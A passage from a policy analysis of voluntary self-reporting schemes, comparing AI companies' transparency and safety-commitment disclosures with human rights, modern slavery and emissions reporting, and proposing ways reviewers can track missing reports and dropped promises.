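Copying is only one possible reason, since some questions are hard for everyone and copyright lawsuits discourage all developers from describing their training data. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Frontier Model Forum, to which both companies belong, coordinates its members' disclosures. Meta is also a member, but its pattern of answers differs markedly from those of the other four members they scored.

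Shared gaps can also close. At the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments scored zero on protecting model weights. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described measures against weight theft, and Wan and colleagues say their questions prompted some of these disclosures. The two studies used different companies and standards, so the change is smaller than it looks. Still, Anthropic and Google both answered their questions, although both companies cite security as a reason to withhold other information.

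Clustering is therefore moderately well supported, but copying remains a guess. The idea that readers treat repeated blanks as warnings has the least support. In the laboratory experiment on disclosure, readers weren't suspicious enough of missing information unless they got repeated feedback, which few of these schemes provide.

### Whether a missed review does harm by itself

Governments sent only 19 of their 313 reports to the torture committee on time, yet the reports became more candid. The committee knew which reports were due from each government, and whenever one arrived, it revisited its earlier recommendations. The Seoul commitments had no such arrangement, so nobody established which of the missing companies had broken their promise.

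Recording a delay did not always undo the damage. xAI published its framework after a watchdog had pointed out the delay, but with fewer specifics than the draft. The signatories of the European disinformation code missed their deadline for indicators of whether the code worked. Researchers noted this, but more than a year later there was only a pilot study. In Australia, the regulator knew that the industry had postponed its review, and when the review eventually opened, its first question was whether to narrow the code. Someone has to notice a missed review before anyone can act on it, but noticing achieves little if they cannot press for it to happen.

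For AI companies, outsiders keep most of the records. According to Zhu, the Midas Project runs a monitor called AI Policy Watchtower that logs edits to companies' policies, including unannounced ones. WBUR's radio story *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covered the accusation in the AI Safety Index that four developers were "moving the goalposts". This kind of record-keeping continues only as long as someone funds it and journalists stay interested.

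No study has compared the same scheme with and without a record of missed reviews. The evidence consists of anecdotes and the case of the torture committee, whose reports may have improved for other reasons. This evidence is enough to reject the claim that lateness alone ruins a scheme, but too weak to show how much harm an unrecorded lapse does.

### Decoupling, learning and the use that readers make of reports

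In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt the formal structures society expects because these bring legitimacy and resources, while the actual work goes on separately. If such decoupling explains what happens to self-reports, companies should improve them most in whatever is easy to display and give unwelcome changes the least publicity.

The cases support both predictions. In the Australian modern slavery statements, staff training rose by 25 percentage points while purchasing practices hardly changed. Zhu found that AI companies failed to clearly announce the change for 74% of the commitments they removed, compared with 52% of those they strengthened. The power companies in the greenhouse gas registry reported emissions cuts while their actual emissions rose.

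Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, reconsidered the idea and pointed out another gap. An organisation can do exactly what its policy describes and still not achieve the policy's purpose. This may describe AI companies better than plain hypocrisy does. In the 2025 index, eight companies listed the safeguards they had added in the later stages of training, but only three published evidence of how well these worked. Even if the other five use every safeguard they list, readers can't tell whether the safeguards help.

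Companies can also decouple policy from practice unintentionally. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies and found that companies under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons, sometimes without anyone planning it.

The main weakness of the explanation is that it can be made to fit almost any result. A sceptic can call an improved report ceremonial and treat a lack of improvement as confirmation. The explanation can be tested properly only where an outside record exists, as it did for American pollution and fuel use. It also does not easily explain damaging admissions, which a company that cared only about appearances would not make. More Australian companies disclosed cases of slavery in their second statements than in their first, and Anthropic revealed that it had left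 a filter off for 11 months.

Creamer and Simmons think self-reporting can improve conduct through four mechanisms, one of which is learning. If learning is at work, the same organisation's reports should get better with practice, even if few people read them, and the gains should be largest where the organisation wanted the result anyway. The torture reports fit this prediction, as does the finding that Responsible Care seemed to reduce accidents but not pollution. Some American companies traced their minerals only after repeatedly having to report that they didn't know where the minerals came from.

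Learning explains much less about the largest AI companies. They had more staff and experience than other companies reporting under the Hiroshima process but sometimes gave less detail. Learning also can't explain why a company would withdraw a figure it already knew how to produce. A company may also just learn what reviewers like to read, which would raise its scores in the same way.

A third account focuses on how readers use the information. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) analysed 18 American and international disclosure policies in *Full Disclosure* and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for. They argue that disclosure works only if readers understand the information and use it in their decisions, and if the disclosers then notice those decisions and respond. Reports should therefore stay informative where readers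 can reward or punish the reporter.

The transparency index offers some support. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored 68 on average, more than twice the average of the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Business customers take on some of a model's risks, so they have a use for what companies disclose. But Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39. All four also wrote their own reports, which tends to raise a company's score, so their customers may not fully explain the higher average.

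The human rights reviews fit this account too, because campaigners, courts and newspapers used them against governments. Creamer and Simmons built their torture study on that idea. The Australian regulator, however, asked companies for the same things four times without being able to make them comply, and the improvement was modest, so attentive readers seem to need some power over the reporter as well.

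American securities filings don't fit the third account well. Investors mostly failed to compare one year's filing with the last, yet the filings stayed informative, probably because companies feared lawsuits. The threat of a lawsuit can evidently replace some of the scrutiny that readers would otherwise have to provide.

*Targeting Transparency*, by Weil, Graham and Fung, also deals largely with a different setting, in which governments compel disclosure, as with the American rule that put calorie counts on menus. Unlike a restaurant under that rule, a company in a voluntary scheme can withdraw when readers put pressure on it, so the pressure may lead to a better report or to none at all.

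On balance, the third account best explains why some schemes did better than others, and decoupling best explains which parts of a report improve. Learning probably matters most in the early rounds. The cases can't fully separate these explanations, because the scheme with the clearest improvement, the human rights reviews, combined repeated practice with active readers. The biological weapons forms would be a useful contrast, since governments have filled them in for almost four decades with few readers, but nobody has scored them.

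### Volunteers and leavers

Organisations that join a voluntary scheme differ from those that stay out, but how they differ varies by scheme. Members of Responsible Care polluted more than comparable firms when the programme began. Power companies in the greenhouse gas registry were much larger than those outside it. New democracies that reported on torture were unusually candid. Researchers therefore cannot correct for selection by assuming that volunteers are always better or always worse than the rest.

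Departures also distort the averages. Twitter left the European code, and excluding it raises the average for the first reports from 1.9 to about 2.0, even though the four remaining companies' answers are unchanged.

The transparency index shows how large the effect can be. The seven companies that sent in reports in 2025 scored 54 on average, and the six that did not scored 25. If the researchers had scored only the companies that took part, as most schemes do, the average would have fallen by four points from the previous year. Because they also scored the six absentees, it fell by 17. The 17-point fall also reflects a change in which companies were scored, since four of the six absentees were new to the index. But a reader who saw only the four-point fall would have missed how little the absentees disclose.

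Even this index leaves out ten of the 23 companies that Wan and colleagues contacted. The ten were unwilling to report, as were six others that the researchers scored anyway. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third argued that this type of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, which is odd because the three highest scorers also sell to businesses.

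Companies can also choose between schemes. Microsoft and Cohere declined to report to the index in 2025, but both filed reports in 2026 under the Hiroshima process, where nobody scores the answers. They may have had other reasons for preferring it, such as the G7's backing. But if companies generally move towards the least demanding scheme, participation in that scheme can grow while readers learn less overall.

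### Features that the comparison favours, and their costs

Reviewers should name the companies that left questions unanswered and ask those questions again in the next round. The OECD, for example, could list every organisation that has reported or pledged to, leave an empty row for each missing report, and begin each company's new form with the questions it skipped last time. The transparency index did something similar within a single round. Its researchers sent draft scores to all 13 companies, including those that had submitted nothing. Companies then clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 19 indicators, and scores rose by about ten points.

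This takes a lot of work. The 2025 index took its team a year, and the UN committees can't keep up with the reports they get. It could also embarrass companies that have good reasons for leaving an item blank. To address this, Wan and colleagues generally gave the point to a company that either said it lacked the information and named who had it, or explained that a contract forbade disclosure. A company can explain a gap in one sentence, and readers then know where to ask next.

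Reviewers should also mark every promise as kept, late, changed or dropped, which requires earlier versions of the framework. As Zhu points out, an auditor who works only from a company's current framework accepts every unannounced change as the new baseline. The review would be quicker if the company listed its changes.

A public tally of broken promises would lead companies to promise less and give them another reason to avoid dates and numbers. Reviewers could make vagueness less advantageous by reporting how many of a company's promises are specific enough to check. A company that had kept three out of three promises would then look less impressive beside one that had kept 15 out of 20.

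A fixed core of questions would let readers compare one year with the next, and a supplement would cover new technology. The core could draw on existing catalogues that Saeri and colleagues point to, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute, which describes 72 kinds of practice and allows extensions for general-purpose AI and for agents. The core should be short, and its questions should have answers that are likely to change, such as how many models a company released and how many of them outsiders tested before release, because a question about whether a company has a policy will get the same "yes" every year.

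Keeping the same questions every year means keeping some bad ones, and it may deter newcomers. According to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the policy research group CAIDP, 25 organisations had published reports by 4 May 2026, the same number as at the end of 2025. The OECD released a simpler form that month, and 19 newcomers had used it by the end of November. Some of them may have been waiting for it, but the scheme would probably still have attracted fewer newcomers if it had kept its first questionnaire.

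Researchers could best judge the schemes that had some outside record to compare with the reports, so at least part of the core should ask for facts that outsiders can check. Companies will resist this most. Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing information about risks could expose a company to lawsuits, which may be one reason companies disclose less about their models' risks than about their capabilities.

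All these features give companies a reason to leave. Suppose 20 companies each give ten useful answers, for a total of 200. If closer follow-up raises this to 14 answers each but drives four companies away, readers get 224. If six left, readers would get only 196. Losing even one company could leave readers worse off if it developed the most capable model. A scheme might therefore start with the easier features, such as naming missing reports, and add questions on sensitive subjects later.

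Reviewers can also make leaving less attractive to companies by continuing to score them after they leave, which AI agents have made easier. On average, for each of the six companies that did not participate in the 2025 index, an agent found information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators and missed information they had found on eight. Experts still had to remove documents that only looked relevant.
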